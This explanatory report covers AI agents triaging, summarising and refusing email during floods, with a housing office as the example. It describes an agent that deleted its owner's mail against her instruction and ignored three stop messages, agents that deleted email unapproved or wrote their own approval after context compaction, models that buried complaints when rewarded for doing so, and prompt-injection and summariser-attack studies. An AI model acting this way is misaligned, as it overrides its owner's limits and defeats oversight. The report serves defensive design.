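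The slides also quote an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review each finding for half an hour would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting fixes. Contrast sells security products and may have picked a striking case, but half an hour is well below the hours or days that Stenberg reports.

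Knowing who sent a report only partly helps in deciding which to read first. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the same scanning service to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. In rare conditions, it could let a hostile server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg writes that the team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. After the 45 mostly trivial findings in November, he said the project might reconsider taking part in the service.

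## Trials of filtering and ranking

When most reports are accurate, as curl's now are, discarding the bad ones saves little time, and the reader has to decide which good ones can wait. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes a program, built at Microsoft, that calculated whether an email could wait. It was meant to interrupt its user only when the expected harm from delay exceeded the expected harm from interruption.

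### Weighing delay against interruption

If a message loses value at a steady rate until somebody reads it, the program should interrupt when

expected loss per hour × hours until the user would look anyway > expected cost of interrupting

None of these is certain, so the program averages over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the housing office's clerk is interviewing a tenant, when an interruption costs $4, and a 30% chance that the clerk is filing, when it costs 50 cents. The expected cost of interrupting is $2.95. A new message has a 10% chance of being urgent, in which case each hour of delay costs $60. Otherwise an hour costs $1, so the expected cost of delay is $6.90 an hour. If the clerk will next check the mail in 30 minutes, waiting costs $3.45, which is more than interrupting, so the program interrupts. It doesn't interrupt if the clerk will check in 20 minutes,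 because waiting then costs only $2.30.

Several messages can share one interruption, so their values add up, and a flood of routine messages can therefore justify interrupting someone. If a routine message has a 1% chance of being urgent, delaying it by half an hour costs about 80 cents, and four such messages together justify an interruption. Horvitz and colleagues limit this problem by making the cost of an alert rise with the amount of information in it. They also warn that adding the values overstates the total when messages concern the same thing, such as 80 reports of one burst pipe.

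Horvitz and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails to estimate urgency. Its clues included whether the user had ever replied to the sender, whether the email went to the user alone, and phrases such as "as soon as possible". One of the researchers then scored 200 emails by hand from 1 to 100, and the program's estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with those scores. The program had clearly learned one person's priorities, but even with a correlation that high it could still badly misjudge one email, which in a housing office might be a report of a gas leak. The researchers distributed an early version widely within Microsoft but report no controlled trial of the interruption rule itself.

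*Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of later work, reports that how much an interruption disrupts someone also varies from person to person. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by giving each one a budget of its user's attention for a task and comparing how well agents use it. A budget would protect the office's staff in a flood, but false alarms could use it up before the gas report arrived.

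### Trimming a page before the agent reads it

Filters can protect the agent's attention as well as the user's. In *FocusAgent*, Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) had a small model read each web page before the main agent did. The small model received the agent's task and the page's text with numbered lines, and listed the lines worth keeping. It was instructed to keep any line it was unsure about. A program then deleted the other lines and left a note of how many it had removed.

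With GPT-5-mini as the trimmer and GPT-4.1 as the agent, trimming removed 61% of the text across 330 routine office tasks. The agent completed 53.2% of them, compared with 53.6% when it read full pages. In a second set of 381 tasks, trimming removed 53% of the text, and the agent completed 39.6%, compared with 36.5% with full pages. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell by four to five points with a different trimmer, mostly because that trimmer removed information the agent needed to understand the page. The success rate of Qwen3-235B, a weaker agent, rose from 27.0% to 38.2% on the office tasks with trimming, which fits Arjmandi's finding that removing distractors helps weaker models more.

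The cost of the office tasks fell by only 31%, because the trimmer still had to read every page in full. A keyword search was cheaper, but when it removed about as much text, the success rate fell to 45.8%, because pages often contain things an agent needs that its task description doesn't mention.

Kerboua and colleagues then added attacks to 114 tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit. A banner or a pop-up told the agent to visit another site, or a banner gave it a task similar to the real one. Their defended agent had both the trimmer and a written warning about attacks, so the fair comparison is with an agent that had only the warning. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

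| Attack | Measure | No defence | Warning only | Warning and trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tasks completed | 51.8% | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Banner | Attacks that worked | 32.4% | 32.1% | 0.9% |
| Banner | Tasks completed | 34.8% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Pop-up | Attacks that worked | 90.4% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Pop-up | Tasks completed | 0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Similar task | Attacks that worked | 66.4% | 44.7% | 0.9% |
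| Similar task | Tasks completed | 5.3% | 33.6% | 47.4% |

Trimming nearly eliminated all three attacks, but the agent still failed almost every task under the pop-up attack. The trimmer had deleted the pop-up from the text, including its close button, which contained the attack. The pop-up stayed open and blocked the page, and the agent could not tell why nothing worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted every pop-up and completed 20.2% of its tasks with the warning alone, but completed only 1.8% when trimming was added.

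The few banner attacks that worked against GPT-4.1 usually did so on pages with little other content. Sometimes the agent had opened an address that did not exist, and attack text dominated the error page. Other times it had opened a single image, and the attack filled the only element on the page. A trimmer selects the useful lines on a page, and these pages had hardly any. An email is more like these pages than like an ordinary web page, because a stranger may have written every line of it.

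### Tests on sorting email

Lucca (2026), in *Measure Before You Train*, compared 11 systems on 231 real emails in Italian and English from one person's inbox. Lucca judged that 68 of them needed a reply or a task. The simplest serious contender was a classifier that weighs the words in each email, trained on about 200 labelled examples. It had the highest accuracy on every label, such as the type of email or whether it was noise, though never significantly ahead of the best language model. But it also ignored more of the important emails than Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized Google model:

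| System | Needed emails ignored, of 68 | Needless tasks created | Useless emails left in the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Word classifier, set to be more cautious | 7 | 3 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3 | 19 | 40 |

The best system depends on how much worse it is to miss an email than to create a needless task. The word classifier does best if a miss is up to six times as bad, and Gemma does best above about seven and a half times. With so few emails, Lucca found no significant difference among the leading systems in the combined harm from both errors. A housing office would still favour the system that misses less, since a missed gas leak is far more than seven times as bad as a wasted phone call.

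None of the 11 systems was a leading model of late 2026. The answers treated as correct are also uncertain. When two other people independently labelled 60 of the emails, they mostly agreed with Lucca about the type of email, but their agreement on whether it needed a reply was barely better than chance. Gemma judged urgency correctly 63% of the time, while a program that always answered "low" would have been right 70% of the time.

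A model can compare messages two at a time instead of scoring each one separately. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) used 1,569 messages from patients and asked models which of two was more medically urgent. Repeated comparisons put a doctor's inbox in order. Two small models trained for this did 15 and 16 points better at sorting inboxes than ordinary models of the same size. The method needs many more questions than scoring does. For the office's 600 daily messages, comparing every pair would take 179,700 questions, although an efficient sorting procedure would need only about 5,500.

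Cost matters more to an email provider than to one office. Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Argo*, estimate that labelling email by importance with GPT-4.1 would cost $5 billion to $10 billion a month at current volumes. They cut the cost about 150-fold by using smaller models, with little loss of quality. But they measured quality against GPT-4.1's own labels, which may themselves be wrong.

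An agent that handles a mailbox must also act on what it reads. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 206 email and calendar tasks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only 33.5% of them, though nearly all its individual tool calls worked. The low score is hard to interpret because 54 of the tasks appeared to need tools or accounts that the agents didn't have. Every model did better on those 54 tasks than on the rest, so the marking was probably too lenient on some of them.

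The owner's instructions can also bias the ranking. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, had six models sort 20 emails for a product manager. The instructions hinted that messages on one topic, such as billing complaints, counted against the agent's performance. The researchers measured how much more often a model buried important messages on that topic than other important messages. When the instructions also permitted manipulation, the difference was 25 to 72 percentage points for four models and about zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When the instructions forbade it, only Llama 3.3 70B still showed a large difference, of about 20 points. A housing office that judges its agent by the number of open damp complaints might therefore miss important ones.

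### The advantage of arriving first

An agent that compares offers may favour whoever answers fastest. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, asked them questions and accepted an offer. Every model tested favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. A business gained 10 to 30 times as much from replying first as from replying third. Its position in the search results made little difference to the stronger models.

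These agents were told to find the lowest price that met all the customer's needs, so they had reason to compare offers. Taking the first acceptable one is sensible if the offers are alike and waiting does harm. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the agents made worse choices, and the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list led agents into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose early offers they then accepted.

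Newer models still show an order effect when they gather evidence step by step. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked ten models questions about invented facts and let them make three tool calls. The first page of results always included one document supporting the right answer and another supporting a wrong answer. Listing the wrong document first made Claude Opus 5 adopt the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 percentage points more often. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. In that version, the models also didn't have to choose which documents to open, so more than the order changed.

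The two models failed for different reasons. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 often didn't open the right one, and in those trials it chose wrongly 43% of the time. It never chose wrongly in the 58 trials where it did open the right document. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the right document but still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of those trials. Requiring the agent to read everything would therefore probably help Opus 5 more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

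Other studies differ on how much the order of a list matters. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shoppers disproportionately chose the first product. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models had only a slight preference for early places in a list of 48, weaker than people's. Part of the explanation may be how much other information the models had to choose by. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) asked models to choose between two software tools. When the descriptions were identical, two small OpenAI models picked the first-listed tool more often than the second by about 72 percentage points. When only one tool covered the region or language in the request, order had no effect on the smaller of the two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward the second-listed tool instead, so moving important items to the top isn't a reliable remedy.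 Showing each pair in both orders is safer, and the kind of ranking Gatto and colleagues used would need this whenever two messages look about equally urgent.

The results suggest that an agent handling a mailbox should collect messages and judge them together, rather than open them until it finds something to do. If the office's agent judged its messages in batches every ten minutes, each would wait five minutes longer on average. A report that plainly mentions gas should skip that wait.

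### Senders who write for the ranking

If a ranking depends on a message's wording, the sender can change the result. Horvitz and colleagues' classifier looked for the phrase "as soon as possible" and a high-priority flag, and anyone can easily add both. A language model can interpret more than a list of phrases, but it still has only the sender's account of the facts.

Wang found that adding four kinds of empty praise, such as "world-class" and "popular", to a tool's description raised its share of choices by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as adding a checkable specification. The smallest model chose tools whose numeric limit was too low for the request, such as 3 recipients for an email to 120 people, 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. A warning about commercial bias changed the behaviour of only one model in five. These were mostly small models choosing tools,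 so a strong model reading email may resist praise better. In the simulated market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored fake awards, fake reviews and planted instructions, while GPT-4o often sent every payment to whoever had planted instructions.

The alternative is to rank by something that the sender can't write into the message. Some products already do this in part. According to Ray and colleagues, Apple Mail lets users name VIP senders, and Outlook uses signals from the user's behaviour. Each kind of evidence is open to a different kind of cheating and misses different honest messages:

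| Basis of the ranking | What a cheat has to do | Honest message it may rank too low |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Choose alarming words | A vague report, such as headaches |
| Verified sender | Use or take over a real tenant's account | A passer-by who smells gas |
| Past relationship | Behave well for months, or take over a trusted account | A tenant who moved in last week |
| Stated deadline | Invent a date, unless the office can check it | A leak, which has no deadline |

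A sender's past relationship with the recipient is easy to look up. When Lucca's inbox held another labelled email from the same address, copying the relationship label (such as client or supplier) from that email was right 98.6% of the time. The best language model got 60% right from the text alone. But copying couldn't be used for the 37% of emails that came from addresses with no other labelled email. Knowing the sender also doesn't show that a message is urgent. At curl, the same scanning service found both a serious flaw and dozens of trivial ones.

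A deadline is strong evidence only if the office can confirm it, for example against a court's calendar. Otherwise it is just more wording.

The office could combine these by ranking messages from senders with a good history higher, without putting those from senders with no history at the bottom. Emergency reports from unknown senders could have their own queue and a guaranteed share of the clerk's time. Fake emergencies would then crowd out other strangers' reports but not those of known tenants. The passer-by who smells gas would still have to compete with the fakes, so there is good reason to post an emergency telephone number on the building.

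### Readers without tools

After trimming and ranking, the agent still reads text that strangers wrote. CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates reading this text from acting. One model receives only the owner's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and returns only the items the plan requires. Ordinary software then runs the plan and checks where each item came from before allowing an action such as sending an email.

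In the housing office, the second model could fill in a form for each message with the flat's number, the type of danger (chosen from a fixed list) and whether anyone is ill. If a message contained a hidden order to send out tenants' phone numbers, only this model would read it, and it can't send anything. The form would also have no place for the order. This protects strongly against distraction attacks because the planted task never reaches the model that decides what to do.

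Reducing messages to fixed fields doesn't stop lies. If a sender falsely reports a gas leak, "gas" will still be entered on the form, and a flood of such messages will look like many real leaks. Fixed fields can still help against emphasis. In Wang's experiment, the smallest model chose a capable tool 49% of the time when given prose that praised the weaker tool, and 88% when given only fields. With prose that contained no praise, the figure was 84%, so the gain came mostly from weakening the effect of the praise.

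A form also leaves out whatever its designer did not expect. One with no field for symptoms would omit the headaches mentioned in the last line of the rent complaint. An "anything else" box would keep them, but would also let a stranger's words reach the acting model. A safer option is a yes-or-no field for "possible danger not listed above", with a person reading each message marked yes.

Defences that restrict what untrusted text can do can also make an agent much less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested two of them, CaMeL and DRIFT. With one of these defences, the success rate of a standard set of attacks on GPT-4o-mini fell from 58.6% to zero, but the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack fell from 66.7% to 26.3%. Four other models with one of these defences completed between 28% and 60% of tasks. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and better planners may lose less. But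 some of the loss is inherent in the design, because a plan written before anyone has read the mail can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever the plumber's email asks". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to agents that work together.

Simpler defences can also stop agents from completing their tasks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a detector for planted instructions cut the share of tasks that an agent completed under attack from about 61% to 32%. Repeating the owner's request instead raised it to about 70%. Such scores can overstate how much a defence hinders the agent, because some attacks in this test replaced information the task required. For example, if an attack has overwritten a bill, no defence can enable the agent to pay it.

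### Urgent messages that a flood buries

Tests of triage rarely measure how often a system ranks urgent messages too low during a flood. Lucca used an ordinary inbox, Singh and colleagues a fixed mailbox of 65 messages, and Zaman and colleagues 20 emails at a time. Only 11 of Lucca's 231 emails were highly urgent. Even if a system caught all 11, its true miss rate could be as high as 24% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages, a tester would need about 300 urgent messages with no misses. At six a day, the housing office would take 50 working days to collect that many.

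The miss rate also has to include urgent messages that the filter flags but the staff don't read in time. Suppose the staff can read 100 flagged messages a day. When 10 of 1,000 messages are urgent, the filter from the false-alarm calculation flags about 59, so the staff would read every urgent message it caught. When 10 of 10,000 are urgent, the filter's own miss rate is still 1%, but it flags about 509 messages. Staff who read these in no particular order would see only about two of the urgent ones that day.

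Before an office relies on an agent, it could test the agent with old emergency reports, including vague ones and ones from unknown senders. It would mix the reports into a normal day's mail, then into ten times that volume, and record how long each one took to reach a person. The extra mail should include fake emergencies as well as routine messages, because a filter that can handle 5,000 parking permit requests may still fail when it receives 500 false reports of gas leaks.

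## Trials of summarising and what summaries lose

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, her large inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction to wait.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

The agent was already archiving old mail in some of Yue's other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which she wrote that she had asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

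The post included a screenshot. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, while it ran commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes. Afterwards the agent admitted breaking her instruction and saved a permanent rule to get explicit approval first, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

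Reports disagree about how much of Yue's mail the agent deleted. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she lost her entire inbox, while Windows Central puts the number of deleted messages in the hundreds. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* mentions thousands of messages and describes the loss as near-total. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete mail. None of these accounts establishes whether she got the mail back.

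The cause is also uncertain, because the summary that replaced the agent's context is not public. Yue had earlier removed every instruction she could find for the agent to be proactive, but she wrote that she might have missed one. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, because she sent those messages after the compaction. Readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, a message containing only the word "stop", but none of her messages in the screenshot consisted of that word alone.

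In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Yue's explanation by recreating the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The agent had to suggest deletions from a mailbox of 460 emails, but not act until told. The mailbox was about 157,000 tokens long, and the program compacted the agent's context at 100,000. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, each time with a different neutral phrase such as "Keep going".

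No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted email without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 continuations, and 28 of those (37%) had unapproved deletions, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction was present. This makes Yue's explanation plausible, although 100 continuations of 20 summaries are weaker evidence than 100 separate trials.

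### How compaction works and why losses add up

Most agent programs compact their context in the same way, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. When the text reaches a set limit, usually 90% to 95% of the context window, the program asks the model to summarise its work. The program then starts a new context with its standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. Some programs also keep the latest exchanges word for word. At the next limit, the model writes a new summary from the old one and whatever has happened since, without going back to the original text.

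Summaries stay short however much text they replace. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, they averaged 672 tokens for a 10,000-token input and 857 for a 100,000-token input. If the housing office's agent compacted a full day's 600 messages into 857 tokens, it would have less than 1.5 tokens per message, so it would have to leave most of them out or merge them.

Losses compound because a detail has to survive every summary. If each summary keeps 90% of the details, about 35% are left after ten. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that 31.5% of facts about events remained after three rounds, which would correspond to keeping about 68% each time. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent read a long document in pieces and had to remember twelve facts. When summaries replaced its memory, it recalled between 33% and 56% of them. It recalled the fewest when it compacted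 most often.

A model may at least report that it has lost something. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which 2,000 facts about drugs were shortened to about a 37th of their length and Claude was then asked about 20 of them. Claude got eight right and answered that it no longer had the other twelve. But a model can report a gap only if somebody asks about the missing fact, and nobody in the housing office would think to ask whether a rent complaint had mentioned headaches.

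*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, is more encouraging. Most models kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed each time they rewrote their memory. An agent that lost a random 8% each time would have 43% left after ten rewrites, but values it keeps using are probably less likely to be lost. However, rewriting the memory at every step raised the bill by 20% to 80%, and some agents kept rechecking results they already had.

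### What summaries drop first

Summaries are especially likely to lose prohibitions. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch without copying the original, using the internet or building a wrapper around the original. These three rules appeared once, in the first message. Despite a request to keep the user's constraints, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of the increase between the first and tenth summaries may therefore be because models that dropped more rules were more likely to reach a tenth summary.

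Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did their tasks about equally well however often they compacted, so an owner who checked only the finished work would not have noticed that rules had been lost. But the loss did not start the cheating in these runs, because the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue. An agent needs to know its goal to continue, but it can keep working without knowing what it must not do.

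Overall, 81% of the instructions in those sessions survived, whereas Wang and colleagues found an average of only 17%. Their tests were harsher because they mostly used open models that wrote very short summaries, and many of the instructions were inserted into conversations about other things. Instructions were most at risk when they came early. With one summariser, 36% survived in the first message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before compaction. This is a problem for owners, who usually give the rules first. Calling an instruction important helped, but in one comparison it only raised survival from 24% to 38%.

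In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after their context is summarised. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. With the full text in view, no model broke a rule. After the context was summarised once, they broke rules 30% of the time, and in a further test the rate reached 78% after four rounds of summarising. Agents never broke the rule when a judging model found it in the summary, but they broke it 38% of the time when it was missing.

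Chen forced the summaries to be short, which exaggerates the problem for products that allow longer ones. But DeepSeek-V4 also broke rules when it used the summarising tools of two existing agent frameworks, in 65% of 20 runs with one and 95% of 20 runs with the other.

The risk depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model read it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek-V4's. An office that uses a cheaper model for summaries should test that model too. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 for norms that models learn in training, such as not revealing secrets. After summarising, the housing office's agent may be more likely to follow "never publish tenants' phone numbers" than "send gas reports to the night engineer, not the front desk".

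None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at taking in new messages without losing earlier constraints, but gives no figure for this.

### Notes, searches and separate readers

An agent can also save information outside the context window. Zeng and colleagues compared several methods on their office tasks, with 128,000 tokens of material. These are the shares of tasks completed:

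| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Running count of space left | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Notes in files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |

Notes seem to have helped the two stronger models more than compaction did. But each figure comes from only 75 runs, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

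A note is useful only if it gets back into the context. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent received ten facts once and then went through many compactions. Without notes, 106 summaries contained none of the facts, and two contained all ten only because one of the agent's own searches had accidentally found them again. With notes, the program itself put all ten facts back into the context 139 times, so their omission from 85 summaries mattered much less.

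In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for details it didn't write down. OpenAI introduced this in September as an experimental option that would become the default within weeks. The company reports no measurements of its effect.

Other experiments suggest when searching the original text helps. In the twelve-fact test, an agent that could retrieve this text recalled about 95% of the facts, however often it compacted. But when Salle and colleagues saved a full copy of the earlier context to disk, the agents' scores did not improve. Most of the useful information in their tasks was already in the agents' own files, so the copy added little. The twelve-fact test also asked for each fact directly, which told the agent what to look for. An agent that has lost a prohibition gets no such prompt and has no reason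 to search for it.

Agents that know something is missing don't always search for it. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), one agent noted that compaction had removed an investigation and guessed what its conclusion had "probably" been. Another found only part of the record and wrongly concluded that it had never verified something.

A third approach is to give parts of the work to separate agents, or helpers, which each have their own context and return short reports. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in an Anthropic framework with helpers, its success rate fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. The model often started helpers without the tools they needed, then had to redo the work and sometimes made up details. Xia and colleagues found that helpers could beat other methods in web searches, but only with a strong model. In the housing office, using a separate agent for each message would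 keep one message from crowding out another. But if a helper reported only "tenant disputes rent increase", its report would lose as much as a summary with the same words.

Recursive language models keep a long input outside the context and read it piece by piece. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the main model writes code that inspects the input, splits it up and sends each piece to another model with a narrower question. The main model then combines the answers and can ask more questions. For the housing office, it might divide the day's mail into 30 batches of 20 messages and ask which ones report a danger. If one answer mentioned headaches, the main model could ask about headaches in all 30 batches. A summary written before that question came up might have left out the answer.

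*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-5-mini, reading recursively, did better than plain GPT-5 on hard tests with long inputs, at a lower cost per question. Compaction can do very badly on such tests. Salle and colleagues cite an agent built on GPT-5 that compacted its input and scored 70.5 on a search test but 0.1 on a test whose answers depend on almost every line. The comparison may be somewhat unfair because the researchers saved money by having the much smaller GPT-5-nano write the summaries, though even an excellent short summary can't preserve almost every line.

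With recursive reading, each new question about the whole day's mail costs another $1.92 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, though a cheaper model could read the batches. The method also misses anything the main model's questions don't cover.

### Writing for the summary

A sender who knows that an agent summarises its mail can write a message meant to dominate the summary. The sender might make the message long, repeat one claim under several headings and label it the most important matter of the day. If the message took up 200 of the summary's 857 tokens, only 657 would be left for the other 599 messages. An honest tenant who sent an eleven-page complaint could have the same effect without intending it.

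Chen also tested whether someone who controls only a document or tool result can get the owner's rule left out of the summary. One attack added a large amount of text, and the other planted an instruction to the summariser. Averaged over the seven models, agents broke the rule 26% of the time with the added text and 28% with the planted instruction, no more than the 30% after ordinary compaction. But the attacks did affect models that otherwise rarely or never broke the rule. The planted instruction raised GLM-5.1's rate from 0% to 22%, and the added text raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 4% to 19%.

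Tailoring the wording to the model made the attack stronger. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke rules 40% of the time after reading a large hostile document without any instruction, and 65% of the time with the most effective instruction. These attacks removed rules, so they don't show how easily a sender could push other people's messages out of a summary.

Merging similar messages can hide one that differs, even without an attack. Suppose 200 tenants write that their heating is off, and one adds that the boiler's flame has turned yellow, which can be a sign of carbon monoxide. The summary "200 tenants report no heating" would omit the warning about the flame, which can't wait. Someone could also hide a complaint deliberately by sending many similar but milder ones.

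The agent could reduce this risk by comparing each message with the merged entry and listing anything the entry leaves out. Running each comparison in a separate session would keep the other 199 messages from influencing the result. This would take 200 short checks, and a sender could still fill the list with invented differences, but somebody would at least see the mention of the yellow flame.

### What should not depend on a summary

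If a summary omits part of the agent's progress, the agent will probably notice when it can't continue, but if the summary omits a rule, the agent may carry on without noticing. Anything whose absence would go unnoticed should therefore be stored outside the summary, under the program's control.

The first priority is to keep the owner's standing instructions, which the program can save word for word and add again after every compaction. When Chen did this, no model broke a rule in the main tests, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. The saved instructions added about 47 tokens each time. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages and list any lasting instructions. The list captured 90% to 95% of them, so the owner should be able to check and correct it. With the list, models chose the action that followed the instruction 93% to 96% of the time,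 up from about 54%. Guessing between the two options would score 50%.

Saved rules are still only text, and a false notice can undermine them. When Chen planted a recent fake operator message cancelling the rules, agents broke them 17% of the time. Telling the agent that no message could override the rules lowered the rate only to 10%. Owners should therefore change rules through a channel that senders can't write to, such as a separate settings page.

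Permissions are safer when the software enforces them than when they appear only in the agent's instructions. The deletion tool in Wang and colleagues' experiment worked without approval. Even when the researchers repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, agents deleted email in 13 of 100 continuations. If the tool had refused to run without the owner's approval, forgetting the instruction would have done no harm.

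The program should also record pending approvals, including exactly what the agent proposed and whether the owner has agreed. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional email and spam. In another, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. With a separate record, neither would count as the owner's consent. Each approval should also cover only the listed emails, so that an owner who agrees to 40 deletions isn't treated as having agreed to empty the inbox.

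Finally, every line of a summary should link to the original messages, which the agent must not be able to delete. An ordinary program can then check that the summary links to all 600 messages, and staff can open any of them. Anyone who read only the summary would still miss the headaches mentioned in the rent complaint. But if a neighbour's carbon monoxide alarm went off on Thursday, the agent could reread all of Monday's messages from that staircase, instead of a line about rent.

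## Refusing, limiting and charging senders

Refusing messages saves an agent from having to read them, which ranking and summarising do not. Companies that run large computer services have the most practice at refusing requests, because their servers often receive more than they can answer.

### Load shedding and quotas

In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, Yanacek describes how overload at Amazon can make itself worse. As requests pile up on a server, each answer takes longer, until the programs that sent them stop waiting. The server keeps working on answers that no program is waiting for, while those programs resend their requests and add to the load.

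Load shedding means that an overloaded server rejects excess requests immediately so that it can answer the rest in time. Engineers judge it by goodput, the number of requests per second that the server answers correctly and soon enough to be useful. In a good design, goodput levels off near the server's limit and stays there as more requests arrive, unlike the output of the people in Miller's experiments.

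Shedding alone doesn't single out whoever caused the flood. An Amazon engineer quoted by InfoQ (2025) calls its effects on customers "generally indiscriminate". Suppose the housing office's clerk can read 80 messages a day. One day, 70 tenants send one message each and another sender sends 5,000. If the office keeps 80 messages at random, each tenant's message has a 1.6% chance of being read.

Quotas limit how much of a service each sender may use. Google's *Handling Overload* gives the example of a service with 10,000 processors. Gmail may use 4,000, Calendar 4,000, Android 3,000 and Google+ 2,000, while any other customer may use 500. The four named limits add up to 13,000, more than the service has, because customers rarely all reach their limits at once. When the service is overloaded, only customers over their limits should get errors.

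Google sets these limits in processor time because some requests take far more of it than others. If the office counted messages, an eleven-page account of a quarrel with a neighbour would use no more of a tenant's allowance than a report of a dripping tap. An allowance of 4,000 tokens a day would cover ten ordinary messages. The office should keep any text beyond that to process later, since the last page may contain a warning.

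A strict daily limit can also block an emergency. If a tenant uses the day's only message to ask about parking at nine, the tenant can't report an alarm at noon. Many services therefore use a token bucket, which gives each sender credits called tokens (unrelated to a language model's tokens). Credits build up at a steady rate to a maximum, and each message uses one. With a maximum of three credits and one new credit a day, the tenant could send both messages. A flooding sender would get three messages through at first and then one a day.

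A service can also share its time fairly without fixed quotas. AWS's *How Amazon SQS fair queues work* describes queues that detect when one customer takes a disproportionate share and deliver other customers' messages first. Brooker (2026), in *SFQ*, praises a simpler method from 1990, which assigns senders at random to a fixed number of lines and serves the lines in turn. With 100 lines, one flooding sender clogs only one line, and any other sender has a 1% chance of being in it.

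Some of these companies' methods would be dangerous if an agent used them to handle mail. Under pressure, Uber serves the newest requests first, because whoever sent the oldest has probably given up. Amazon discards requests that have passed their deadline. With either method, an agent could neglect a tenant who reported gas at six in the morning and still needs help at noon.

### False identities

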